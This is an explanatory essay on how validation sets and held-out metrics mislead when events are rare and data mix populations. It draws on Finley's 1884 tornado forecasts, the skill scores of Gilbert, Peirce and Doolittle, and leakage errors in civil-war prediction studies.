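# Why validation sets and held-out metrics mislead when events are rare and data mix several populations

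## How data are split and what the test score measures

A predictive model uses known facts about a case, such as a patient's blood results or this morning's air pressure, to forecast something unknown, such as whether the patient has sepsis or whether a tornado will form. Developers fit the model to past cases with known outcomes, then judge it by a held-out metric, which is its score on cases not used in the fitting. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) calls this split of the data the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

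Most held-out metrics average over cases, which makes them unreliable in two common situations. If the event a model should detect happens once in a thousand cases, the other 999 largely determine the average, so the model can miss every event and still score well. If the data mix several populations, the largest population mostly determines the average, and the model can fail in a smaller one with little effect on the score. The two problems often occur together because a small population usually contains very few events.

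### Training, validation and test sets

Fitting a model means adjusting its parameters until its predictions come close to the known outcomes in the training set. Part of each outcome follows a pattern that will recur and part is chance, and the fitting procedure cannot separate them. A flexible enough model can therefore match its training set almost perfectly and still predict new cases no better than random guessing. *Machine learning-based clinical prediction modeling* (2020), a guide for clinicians, concludes that nobody should report training-set performance as evidence that a model can predict.

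For squared error, the size of this optimism has an exact expression, which the study notes *Model Assessment and Selection* set out. Take N training cases with outcomes yᵢ and fitted predictions ŷᵢ, and imagine drawing fresh outcomes for the same N inputs. On average, the error on the fresh outcomes exceeds the training error by

(2/N) × Σ Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

The covariance measures how strongly a case's own outcome affects the model's prediction for that case. For a model that memorises its training data, the covariance equals the noise variance σ² for every case. Its training error is zero and its error on fresh outcomes is 2σ², so the gap is 2σ². An ordinary linear regression with 20 coefficients and 200 cases has a gap of 0.2σ². The gap widens with more parameters and narrows with more data.

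Held-out data remove this optimism, but people use them both to assess a finished model and to choose between candidates, and these two purposes interfere with each other. Sheldon (2014), in the lecture slides *Methodology*, gives the example of a postal service that uses software to tell handwritten 4s from 9s and pays a dollar for every mistake. The service wants to assess the finished model so that it can budget for next year's mistakes. It also wants to choose the software setting that will make the fewest mistakes, and the data used for this choice are called the validation set.

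Choosing a model by its validation score tends to make that score too optimistic as an estimate of future performance. Suppose two models have the same true error, and each validation estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. If we choose the model with the lower estimate, that estimate is too high only when both are, which happens 25% of the time if they are independent. The chosen model therefore looks better than it is 75% of the time, as lecture slides from Georgia Tech point out, even though neither estimate was biased before the choice. *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015) calls this error selection-induced bias, and *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (2023) shows that it grows with the number of candidates.

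The selection bias is also larger when the score is noisy, as scores that depend on rare events are. If 20 models each truly detect 20% of events, and each is scored on its own validation set with 25 events in it, the best of the 20 will typically appear to detect about 35%. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) shows mathematically that the bias arises mostly in small samples. It builds up while the candidates are close together and becomes negligible once one is clearly ahead.

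Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, measured the effect on 13 benchmark datasets. They tuned the settings of one type of classifier in two ways. In the careful version, they repeated the tuning in every round of testing, leaving out that round's test cases. In the careless version, which they had seen in published studies, they tuned once on all the data and then split the same data for testing. The careless version gave a lower error rate on all 13 datasets, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points. The largest gap was on breast cancer data, where the error rate was 26.3% instead of 27.5%. Three different classifiers that Cawley and Talbot tested carefully on the same data had error rates within about 0.2 points of one another, so the bias could easily have decided which of them looked best.

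Too much tuning can make the model worse as well as making its score misleading. In another experiment, Cawley and Talbot drew 1,000 samples of 64 cases from an artificial problem for which they could compute a model's true error. As tuning went on, the validation error kept falling, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, because later adjustments fitted quirks of the sample.

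A fair estimate of a model's error on new data therefore needs a third set, the test set, which is not used to fit or choose the model. A textbook passage that Sheldon reproduces recommends keeping this set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. It gives 50% for training and 25% each for validation and testing as a typical split, but warns that there is no general rule. If an analyst uses the test set repeatedly and picks the model with the lowest test error, the test set becomes a second validation set.

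When data are too scarce to split into training, validation and test sets, analysts use cross-validation. They cut the data into k equal parts (usually 5 or 10), fit the model k times, leaving out a different part each time, and average the k scores on the parts left out. Using cross-validation both to choose a model and to assess it takes two nested loops. Each time the outer loop leaves out a part, analysts repeat every choice in the inner loop using only the remaining data, then score the chosen model on the part left out.

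The terms vary between fields, and in medicine "validation" usually means testing a finished model. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes internal validation, which uses data from the population that supplied the training set, from external validation, which uses data from another place, period or setting. Its running example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The model's developers used data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, and the external validation used data from 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019.

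Using these three sets assumes that the cases in them resemble the cases the model will meet in use. Formally, each case is an independent draw from one probability distribution. Sheldon pictures a huge bag of cases from which both the training examples and all future examples come. A random split makes the test set resemble the training set, but it does not make either resemble next year's patients. It also does not prevent leakage, in which the model receives information it would lack in real use.

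In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) use the term "test data validity" for the assumption that test data represent real use well. They examined 195 papers with model evaluations from leading conferences on language and image processing. In 175 of them, researchers tested on data drawn like the training data, and in 53 they tested on data drawn differently, with some doing both. Testing on data drawn like the training data is reasonable for comparing learning methods, but it gives weaker evidence for deciding whether to use a particular model in a particular hospital.

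### Metrics for yes-or-no predictions

The choice of metric matters even where the assumption holds exactly. Suppose a model screens 10,000 people for a disease. Group A has 9,500 people, of whom 95 have the disease, and Group B has 500, of whom 25 have it. A person with the disease is an event, or positive, and everyone else is a negative. The share of events, called the prevalence or base rate, is 1.2% overall.

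| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Events | 95 | 25 | 120 |
| Events caught | 76 | 5 | 81 |
| Events missed | 19 | 20 | 39 |
| False alarms | 94 | 5 | 99 |
| Accuracy | 98.8% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Recall | 80% | 20% | 67.5% |
| Precision | 44.7% | 50% | 45% |
| False positive rate | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.0% |

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct. The model's predictions are correct for 9,862 people, or 98.6%. A rule that predicts "no" for everyone is correct for 9,880 people, or 98.8%, but identifies no positive cases. In group B, the model and the rule have the same accuracy, 95%.

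Recall, which medicine calls sensitivity, is the share of events that the model flags, here 81 of 120. Precision, or positive predictive value in medicine, is the share of flagged cases that are events, here 81 of 180. The false positive rate is the share of negatives that the model flags, here 99 of 9,880, and equals one minus what medicine calls specificity. Pooled recall, at 67.5%, is much more informative than accuracy, but it doesn't show that the model misses four out of five events in group B.

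The rule that always answers "no" has the higher accuracy because accuracy gives a miss and a false alarm the same weight. Few users would weight them equally. For ADNEX, Van Calster and colleagues describe a common recommendation to offer advanced surgery when the probability of malignancy reaches 10%, which implies that the benefit of treating a malignant tumour is nine times the harm of an unnecessary operation. If a miss in the screening example counts as much as nine false alarms, the weighted total of errors is 120 × 9 = 1,080 for the always-"no" rule and 39 × 9 + 99 = 450 for the model, so the model is much better despite its lower accuracy.

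A fitted model can end up behaving like the always-"no" rule. In *M12*, a set of course notes, Rudzicz simulates 2,000 card transactions, about 5% of them fraudulent, and trains a standard classifier on them. When Rudzicz flags the transactions that the classifier gives at least a 50% probability of fraud, accuracy on the test set is 94.8% and recall is zero. With the threshold lowered to 5%, the same classifier catches 71% of the frauds at a precision of 15%, so it had learned something about fraud, and the 50% threshold was the problem.

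Precision depends on how common the event is as well as on the model. Writing r for recall, f for the false positive rate and π for prevalence,

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

In the example, this gives 0.0081 / (0.0081 + 0.0099) = 45%. If recall and the false positive rate stay the same and prevalence falls to 0.12%, precision falls to about 7%, and the number of false alarms for each correct alarm rises from about one to twelve or thirteen. If prevalence rises to 12%, precision rises to 90%. Varoquaux concludes in a lecture on model evaluation that precision characterises the dataset as well as the classifier. In the table, precision is higher in group B than in group A because events are five times as common in B, even though the model is far worse at finding them there.

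Varoquaux suggests using the likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the false positive rate, to apply a result from one prevalence to another. Multiplying this ratio by the odds of an event in the new population gives the odds that a flagged case is an event. The method works only if recall and the false positive rate stay the same in the new population, and in a mixed population they may not. The likelihood ratio is about 80 in group A, 19 in group B and 67 in the pooled data, so the pooled figure matches neither group.

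Recall, precision and the false positive rate all depend on a threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve removes this dependence by plotting recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. AUROC is the area under this curve, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen event receives a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. A random ranking has an AUROC of 0.5, whatever the prevalence, and a perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. It depends on prevalence because precision does, and a random ranking of the 10,000 people would have an AUPRC of about 0.012. Statisticians disagree about which of the two measures suits rare events.

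Both areas depend only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues observe that dividing every probability from ADNEX by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but no woman would then reach the threshold for advanced surgery. Detecting this error requires checking calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and how often the event occurs. The simplest check compares the average predicted probability with the prevalence. Stricter checks test whether, for example, about 10% of the people who receive a prediction of 10% turn out to have the event.

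A model can be well calibrated on pooled data and still make large errors in each group. For example, a model that assigns a risk of 1.2% to all 10,000 people is perfectly calibrated on the pooled data, since 1.2% of them have the disease. But its AUROC is 0.5, and it understates the risk in group B by a factor of four.

Some scores reward both calibration and ranking. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best score on average by stating the true probabilities. One such rule is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for an event and 0 otherwise. A score can be proper without giving extra weight to rare events or small groups.

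### Which scores are averages of subgroup scores

Accuracy in the whole dataset is the average of the accuracies in the subgroups, weighted by their size. If subgroup g holds a share w_g of the cases, then

pooled accuracy = Σ w_g × accuracy_g

In the example, 0.95 × 98.8% + 0.05 × 95.0% = 98.6%. The same identity holds for mean squared error and any other score that is a plain average over cases, and it limits how much a small group can affect the pooled score. If accuracy in group B fell by 20 percentage points, pooled accuracy would fall by one point, and a gain of slightly more than one point in group A would offset that.

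Pooled recall is also an average across groups, but weighted by each group's share of the events. Group B holds 5% of the people and 21% of the events, so pooled recall reflects performance on group B better than pooled accuracy does. Weighting the two recalls by group size would give 77% instead of the correct 67.5%.

Pooled precision weights each group's precision by its share of the flags, which depends on the model. If a worse model raised 95 false alarms in group B instead of 5, with everything else unchanged, precision in B would drop from 50% to 5%. An average weighted by group size would fall only to about 43%, but pooled precision would fall to 30%, because group B would supply 100 of the 270 flags.

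Changing the mix of groups changes the pooled scores, even if the model performs the same within each group. In a clinic where half of the 10,000 patients belonged to group B, the model would catch 40 of the 50 events in group A and 50 of the 250 in group B. Recall would be 30%, so the test set's 67.5%, though correct for its own mix of patients, would be a bad estimate for this clinic.

Only results for each group would have given a warning, but Hutchinson and colleagues found that researchers in their sample rarely broke their metrics down by subgroup. They attribute this to a habit of comparing predictions with outcomes and disregarding the inputs once the model has used them. Without the inputs, an evaluator can't tell which groups the missed cases came from.

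AUROC is even further from a size-weighted average, because it compares pairs of people who may come from different groups. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, introduced the cross-group AUC (xAUC) for these mixed pairs, defined as the probability that an event from one group scores higher than a negative from the other. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a study of biased labels in clinical data, decomposes pooled AUROC for two groups into a sum of four terms, each weighted by its share of all pairs of an event and a negative. The shares for the screening example are as follows.

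| Event from | Negative from | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 75.4% |
| B | B | 1.0% |
| A | B | 3.8% |
| B | A | 19.8% |

A doctor treating only patients in group B would care about how well the model ranks them against one another, but this ranking makes up only 1% of the pooled AUROC. Going from a perfect ranking to a random one within B would lower the pooled AUROC by 0.005. The comparison of B's events with A's negatives has nearly 20 times the weight, and a model can do well on it by giving everybody in B a high score, even if it can't distinguish B's sick members from its healthy ones. A model that used only a person's group would have an AUROC of 0.5 within each group and 0.58 overall.

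According to *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025), a model may also rank cases well within every subgroup but have a poor pooled AUROC, if the same score means different things in different subgroups. The pooled AUROC is therefore not an average of the subgroup AUROCs, nor an upper or lower bound on them.

### Metrics for numerical predictions

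When the outcome is a quantity, such as a temperature or the demand for electricity, the usual metrics start from the error of each prediction, the difference between it and the outcome. Mean squared error (MSE) averages the squares of the errors. Its square root, RMSE, is in the units of the outcome. R-squared compares the MSE with the variance of the outcomes:

R² = 1 − MSE / variance

R² is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for a model that always predicts the overall mean, and negative for a model that predicts worse than that.

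When data mix populations, differences between the group means add to the variance in this formula and can raise R². If two groups of equal size have means 10 apart and a variance of 1 within each group, each group mean lies 5 from the overall mean, so the pooled variance is 1 + 5² = 26. A model that predicts the group's mean for every case has an MSE of 1 and a pooled R² of 1 − 1/26, or 0.96. Within either group its R² is 0, because it gives every member the same prediction. All the variance it explains comes from the difference between the groups, which the user may already have known about.

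RMSE has a weakness with rare events, even though squaring gives large errors extra weight. Rudzicz compares two simulated forecasts of electricity demand over 30 days. One is slightly off every day. The other is about as accurate as the first on 27 days but overshoots by roughly 30 megawatt-hours on the remaining three. Those three days raise the MSE from 10.8 to 104.3 and push R² from 0.85 to below zero, so the problem is easy to detect in this example.

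But those bad days were a tenth of the sample. Suppose instead that a forecast has an error of 1 on 999 days and an error of 10 on the day of a record storm. The MSE is (999 × 1 + 100) / 1,000 = 1.099, and the RMSE is 1.05. If the error on the storm day had also been 1, the RMSE would have been 1. Two models could easily differ by 0.05 for reasons unrelated to storms.

Rudzicz suggests using the mean absolute error or a measure of the maximum error when spikes are catastrophic. The mean absolute error seems to be the wrong choice, because it gives large errors less weight than squared error does. In the storm example, it rises only from 1 to 1.009. The maximum error and a separate score for extreme days both reflect the storm.

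### How much a few events can establish

Reporting recall separately for group B reveals the model's failure there, but the estimate is imprecise. The model caught 5 of 25 events, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 39% by Wilson's method for proportions. The interval for group A is about 71% to 87%. The pooled accuracy of 98.6% is the least useful figure in the evaluation, although it is the most precise, with a margin of about 0.2 percentage points either way.

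According to the online text *Train, Validation, and Test Sets*, the standard error of a held-out score generally shrinks with the square root of the number of test cases. For recall, only the events count as cases. Halving the width of group B's interval would take about 100 events, which at a prevalence of 5% means testing 2,000 people from group B instead of 500. Of the 195 papers that Hutchinson and colleagues examined, 26 reported error bars or any other measure of variation, so readers often cannot tell how uncertain a score is.

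A test may also find no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. They say it is valid for n above 30. At this level of confidence, a surgeon with 100 operations and no complications can rule out only complication rates above about 3%.

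*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, notes that the rule also applies within subgroups, where n is the size of the subgroup. If the screening model had caught all 25 events in group B, its recall in the test would have been 100%, but the data would still have been compatible with a model that misses one event in nine (with so few events the exact bound is 11%, slightly below the rule's 12%). Showing that the model misses fewer than 1% of group B's events would take 300 events with no misses. That would require 6,000 people from group B, or 120,000 people in all if the test set had the same mix of groups as before.

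## Finley's tornado forecasts of 1884

As early as 1884, a rule that always answers "no" made Sergeant John Finley's tornado forecasts look poor by comparison. In 1882, the US Army Signal Corps, which then ran the country's weather service, had put Finley in charge of studying tornadoes. He drew up 15 rules for recognising dangerous weather, beginning with a well-defined area of low pressure, as Geelhart recounts in *John P. Finley's Rules for Tornado Forecasting*.

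From March to May 1884, Finley made forecasts for 18 districts east of the Rocky Mountains. Twice a day, he used the latest weather map to state whether conditions in each district were favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes over the next eight hours (16 hours for the morning forecasts in May). A "favourable" forecast counted as correct if a funnel cloud appeared inside the district in that time. In July he published success rates of over 95%. According to CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, some districts scored 100% in all three months. Any district with no tornadoes would score 100% if Finley never forecast one there.

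Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, a history of the dispute that followed, pools Finley's counts into one table.

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, an accuracy of 96.6%. In August a correspondent who signed only as "G." wrote in *Science* that "an ignoramus in tornado studies" could get 95% by predicting no tornadoes all season. In September the geologist Grove Karl Gilbert calculated that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%.

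A forecaster's accuracy minus that of the "never" rule, which always forecasts no tornado, is (hits − false alarms) / total. The forecaster therefore beats the rule only if more than half of the tornado forecasts come true. Finley had 28 hits and 72 false alarms, so he was less accurate than the rule. Gilbert traced the fallacy to treating forecasts of a rare event and forecasts of its absence as equally difficult.

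### The replies of Gilbert, Peirce and Doolittle

Gilbert proposed two replacements for accuracy. His "ratio of verification" leaves out the 2,680 easy correct negatives:

hits / (hits + false alarms + misses) = 28/123 = 0.228

Some of the hits could still be luck. Tornadoes occurred on 51 of 2,803 occasions, so 100 forecasts scattered at random would hit, on average, 100 × 51/2,803 = 1.8 tornadoes. Gilbert's "ratio of success" subtracts these chance hits from both the numerator and the denominator, which gives 26.2/121.2 = 0.216.

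The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce took another route in November. He imagined that an infallible forecaster had made a share i of the forecasts, and that someone guessing "tornado" with a fixed probability q had made the rest. Recall would then be i + (1 − i)q and the false positive rate would be (1 − i)q. Subtracting one from the other leaves i, so Peirce's measure of success is

recall − false positive rate = 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.523

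Finley's table matches the results expected if he had known the right answer 52% of the time and guessed at random the rest of the time, predicting a tornado in about one guess out of 18.

The mathematician Myrick Doolittle wanted to give credit both for catching tornadoes and for issuing forecasts that came true. He multiplied Peirce's measure by a second difference, the share of tornado forecasts followed by a tornado minus the share of "no tornado" forecasts followed by one. For Finley this gives 0.523 × (0.280 − 0.009) = 0.142. The index equals the square of the ordinary correlation coefficient between forecast and outcome, both coded as 0 or 1. That coefficient, now known in machine learning as the Matthews correlation, is 0.377 for Finley. It is more informative than Doolittle's index because squaring loses the sign, so the index also gives a perfect 1 to a forecaster who is wrong every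 time.

In 1888 Doolittle also applied Gilbert's correction for chance to accuracy. Random forecasts in the same proportions as Finley's would have been right 94.7% of the time, and Finley's accuracy was 0.355 of the way from there to 100%. Doolittle claimed no scientific value for this number. He thought the real mistake was averaging success rates over "heterogeneous classes of predictions", and that correcting the average for chance only made its worthlessness harder to see.

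*Looking Into the i of the Storm* (Beh, 2024) notes that these replies came 15 to 20 years before the main work of Francis Galton and Karl Pearson on such tables. Few people outside meteorology read them, and later researchers kept reinventing the scores, as Murphy shows with several cases. Gilbert's first ratio reappeared as the threat score in 1949 and as the critical success index in 1975, and ecologists and computer scientists know it as the Jaccard coefficient. His second became the Gilbert skill score, or equitable threat score. Hogan, Ferro and colleagues argued in *Equitability Revisited* that the name "equitable threat score" is misleading, because different kinds of random forecast receive the same expected score only in very large samples. Doolittle's 1888 score is named after Heidke, who published it in 1926. Peirce's measure is known as Youden's J in medicine (from 1950) and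 as the true skill statistic in weather forecasting (from 1987). A close variant is named after the Dutch meteorologist Kuipers.

Two scores now common in machine learning can be computed from Gilbert's and Peirce's measures. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, equals 2v/(1 + v), where v is Gilbert's first ratio, so F1 and v always rank forecasters in the same order. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, equals (1 + Peirce's measure)/2.

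### Why one table gives such different scores

The table below compares Finley with the "never" rule and with a hypothetical forecaster who issues 500 tornado forecasts, compared with Finley's 100. The hypothetical forecaster correctly predicts 40 tornadoes, misses 11 and issues 460 false alarms.

| | Finley | Never | Over-forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 98.2% | 83.2% |
| Recall | 54.9% | 0% | 78.4% |
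| Precision | 28% | undefined | 8% |
| Ratio of verification (threat score) | 0.228 | 0 | 0.078 |
| Ratio of success | 0.216 | 0 | 0.062 |
| F1 | 0.371 | 0 | 0.145 |
| Heidke score | 0.355 | 0 | 0.116 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.377 | undefined | 0.215 |
| Peirce's measure | 0.523 | 0 | 0.617 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.761 | 0.5 | 0.809 |

The "never" rule ranks first on accuracy, the over-forecaster ranks first on Peirce's measure and balanced accuracy, and Finley ranks first on the other combined scores. Most of this disagreement comes from how many false alarms cancel out one extra hit under each score. The number is one for accuracy and 1/v, or 4.4 at Finley's level, for Gilbert's first ratio and F1. For Peirce's measure it is 54, because an extra hit adds 1/51 and a false alarm subtracts 1/2,752. The over-forecaster gets 12 more hits than Finley with 388 more false alarms, or about 32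 per extra hit, so it ranks above him on Peirce's measure.

A forecaster can expect to raise Peirce's measure by forecasting a tornado whenever its probability exceeds the prevalence, which was 1.8% in Finley's data. As events become rarer, false alarms lower the measure by less, and it approaches recall.

None of these exchange rates was based on the harm a missed tornado does. If preventing one miss is worth more than 72/28 = 2.6 false alarms, Finley's forecasts are better than never forecasting a tornado. They remain the most useful of the three until preventing a miss is worth more than 32 false alarms, when the over-forecaster becomes better. Peirce's own paper included a formula for the average profit per forecast, which anyone who knew the costs could have used to decide which forecasts were best.

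Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, defend Peirce's measure as the only adequate one in the literature. They argue that a measure of skill should correct for chance, penalise misses more than false alarms when events are severe, and take the weather as the standard for judging forecasts. They reject every score that includes precision on the last ground, since a forecaster tries to match the weather and cannot change it. They accept that Peirce's measure encourages over-forecasting, but regard this as a consequence of one of its merits.

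Their argument is persuasive against accuracy but less so against precision. People who hear a tornado warning don't yet know whether a tornado will come, and precision is the chance that the warning is right. The extra weight on misses also depends on how rare the event is, not on how much harm it does, so an equally rare but harmless cloud would receive the same weight as a tornado.

The choice of score also affects which model people use. Ebert and Milne discuss an avalanche forecasting method that finds the past days most similar to today and predicts an avalanche if at least k of them had one. On Swiss data, Peirce's measure is highest at k = 2 and the Heidke score at k = 3. On Scottish data, where avalanches were more common, Peirce's measure is highest at k = 3 and the Heidke score at k = 5. On the Swiss data, accuracy would be highest with k set so high that the method never predicted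 an avalanche, because at every setting at least 70% of its avalanche forecasts were wrong.

A change in threshold can also look like a change in forecasting ability. Glahn (2005) describes how the meteorologist Harold Brooks analyzed 18 years of US tornado warnings. Forecasters correctly warned of more tornadoes in the late 1990s than earlier in the decade, but they also issued slightly more false alarms. Brooks interpreted this to mean that forecasters had become more willing to issue warnings, while the underlying quality of their forecasts had stayed roughly constant.

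### When the event becomes rarer still

Meteorologists often want to compare forecasts of ordinary rain with forecasts of extreme rain, but most of these scores are unsuitable for that comparison. Suppose an event has prevalence p, and a forecaster predicts it exactly as often as it happens, with recall r. Then F1 equals r, Gilbert's first ratio is r/(2 − r), Peirce's measure is close to r when p is small, and accuracy is 1 − 2p(1 − r). In practice, recall falls as events become more extreme and rarer, so the first three scores fall towards 0 while accuracy rises towards 1, whether the forecaster is good or bad.

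Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008), in *The extreme dependency score*, proposed measuring how fast recall falls instead. Random forecasts have a recall of p, so an event ten times rarer means a tenth of the recall. For a better forecaster, recall falls more slowly, roughly in proportion to p^δ with δ below 1. Their score is

(log p − log r) / (log p + log r)

and it tends to (1 − δ)/(1 + δ), which is 0 for random forecasts and 1 for forecasts whose recall doesn't fall at all.

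They tested the score on 6,266 forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland. As they raised the amount of rain that counted as an event, the score settled near 0.65 for the UK Met Office's model and near 0.35 for a simple rule that predicted a repeat of the last six hours. At those scores, each time the event becomes ten times rarer, the model's recall falls to about 62% of its previous value and the simple rule's falls to about 33%. Both forecasts' results on the older scores fell towards zero.

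The formula contains no false alarms, however, so anybody who always forecasts the event gets a perfect 1. It also changes with prevalence even when recall and the false positive rate stay the same. In 2011 Ferro and Stephenson, in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, repaired both faults by replacing p with the false positive rate f:

EDI = (log f − log r) / (log f + log r)

An EDI of 0.5 means recall is the cube root of the false positive rate, so a recall of 10% with a false positive rate of one in a thousand scores the same as a recall of 1% with a false positive rate of one in a million. A second version, SEDI, adds terms that keep the score the same when events and non-events are swapped.

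These indices do not remove the incentive to over-forecast. Finley's EDI is 0.72 and the over-forecaster's is 0.76, and SEDI also rises, from 0.75 to 0.77. Ferro and Stephenson insist that users first adjust the forecasts so that they predict the event as often as it occurs. This is easy with rainfall forecasts, where users can move the threshold, but impossible with Finley's, which were only "favourable" or "unfavourable". The adjusted score also no longer describes the warnings people received, so it needs to appear beside the ratio of forecasts to events, which was about two for Finley.

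Forecasters have adopted the indices anyway. *Evaluation of SPC Outlooks using the Symmetric Extremal Dependency Index* (Hitchens and Brooks, 2014) applied SEDI to outlooks from the US Storm Prediction Center. In September 2026, Odak, Perić and Lozuk of Croatia's weather service were due to present work on using EDI for more common events too.

### How good the forecasts were

Finley's critics didn't think his forecasts were worthless. Gilbert's paper, which Halbert (2021) quotes in *Library Series*, called the results "encouraging progress". Finley's 28 hits were 15 times the number expected by chance. A tornado followed 28% of his "favourable" forecasts and 0.9% of his "unfavourable" ones, so the odds of a tornado were 45 times as high after the first as after the second. (CAWCR describes this as odds of 45 to 1 that a tornado forecast would be a hit, which cannot be right when 72 of the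 100 were false alarms.)

Part of this success could have come from knowing where and when tornadoes usually strike. Halbert suspects that a forecast based only on that knowledge would have done about as well, but gives no calculation. This seems unlikely, because to score 28 hits with 100 random forecasts, someone would have had to narrow the 2,803 occasions down to 182 that included every tornado. Someone who knew only that all the tornadoes would fall in, say, five of the 18 districts would have scored just six or seven hits.

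The pooled table also hides large differences between Finley's forecasts.

| | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Accuracy | Accuracy of "never" | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 6 | 37 | 7 | 93.9% | 98.3% | 14% |
| April | 11 | 14 | 3 | 98.2% | 98.5% | 44% |
| May, 8-hour | 8 | 2 | 6 | 98.6% | 97.5% | 80% |
| May, 16-hour | 3 | 19 | 7 | 95.2% | 98.1% | 14% |

(Murphy prints 94.3% for March, but 727 correct forecasts out of 774 is 93.9%.) Finley's afternoon forecasts in May beat a policy of never forecasting a tornado, even on accuracy, although Gilbert wrote that this policy would have beaten Finley in every period. Precision ranged from 14% to 80%, while accuracy varied by less than five percentage points. The 80% is a very rough estimate because it is based on only ten tornado forecasts.

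Finley asked several people to join the discussion, and one of them, the meteorologist Henry Allen Hazen, attacked Gilbert's scoring. In *Verification of Tornado Predictions* (1887), Hazen pointed out that a tornado five miles outside the predicted district counted twice against the forecaster, as a false alarm in one district and a miss in the next. Observers also failed to report some tornadoes, and the scoring lumped together districts that had one tornado a year with districts that had thirty.

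For June 1885 Hazen counted 8 hits, 32 false alarms and 13 misses, which gave a ratio of verification of 15%. Giving partial credit for near misses raised the figure to 49%. But Hazen chose the weights for partial credit after studying the same forecasts and tornadoes, and did not calculate what random forecasts would score under the same rules. Another meteorologist, George Curtis, raised the ratio for the same month from 21% to 40% by merging neighbouring districts.

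Curtis concluded that fixed districts were the wrong basis for the forecasts, and proposed drawing a rectangle on each day's map wherever tornadoes seemed likely. But the Signal Corps was moving away from tornado forecasts. In 1887 its chief, Adolphus Greely, wrote that predicting a tornado for a whole state or county would do more harm than the tornado itself, and for many years official US forecasts avoided the word "tornado". The weather service began issuing tornado forecasts in the early 1950s and soon adopted rectangles much like those Curtis had described.

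## Civil war prediction, leakage and too few events

Civil war outbreaks are as rare in the data political scientists use as tornadoes were in Finley's table. A typical dataset has one row for each country in each year. Each row records whether a civil war began, along with facts such as income per head, the share of rough terrain and the degree of democracy. One widely used version has 116 outbreaks in 6,363 rows, a prevalence of 1.8%.

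For decades researchers analysed civil war data with logistic regression, which gives each variable a fixed weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. Between 2016 and 2019, four papers in leading political science journals reported that more complex methods did better, in some cases by a wide margin. Most of these methods combine many decision trees. A random forest averages the trees' predictions, while AdaBoost adds trees one at a time, giving more weight to the cases that earlier trees got wrong.

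Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, started from 124 papers and reran the code of the 12 that predicted civil war, tested on held-out data and shared their complete code and data. They found errors in four papers, the only four that claimed an advantage for complex models. In each case the error was leakage, and correcting it removed all or nearly all of the advantage.

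### The errors in the four papers

An appendix to the 2022 preprint *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* examines the papers one by one. In 2016, Muchlinski and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.94 for a random forest on a test set of 896 country-years after 2000, which contained 19 outbreaks. More than 95% of the values in that test set were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables were blank in every row. The team filled the gaps by imputation, which estimates missing values from the other columns. They imputed the training and test data together and included the outcome as one of the columns. Each test row's outcome therefore helped fill in its missing values, so war years received values associated with war in the training data.

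This helped the random forest more than it helped logistic regression. One of the forest's most important variables was the share of agricultural exports in the economy. Its recorded values for war and peace overlapped a great deal, but its imputed values hardly overlapped. The imputed values for peaceful years also lay in a narrow range. A forest can single out such a range, whereas logistic regression can only raise or lower the predicted risk steadily as the variable increases.

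Kapoor and Narayanan reproduced the effect with artificial data. They gave 1,000 "war" cases and 1,000 "peace" cases a single variable that was on average one standard deviation higher in war. No rule using that variable can classify more than about 69% of these cases correctly. They then deleted between 0% and 95% of the values and imputed the missing ones using the training and test sets together. The random forest's measured accuracy rose as they deleted more values.

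Two published critiques of the 2016 paper missed the problem, and it was still there in the revised code that Muchlinski's team released in reply. One of those critiques, Wang (2019), had the same problem, as did Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) before it. Both split Muchlinski's filled-in copy of an older dataset into training and test sets, but the imputation had already used the whole dataset. The copy also had "peace" in 777 rows for which the original dataset recorded no outcome.

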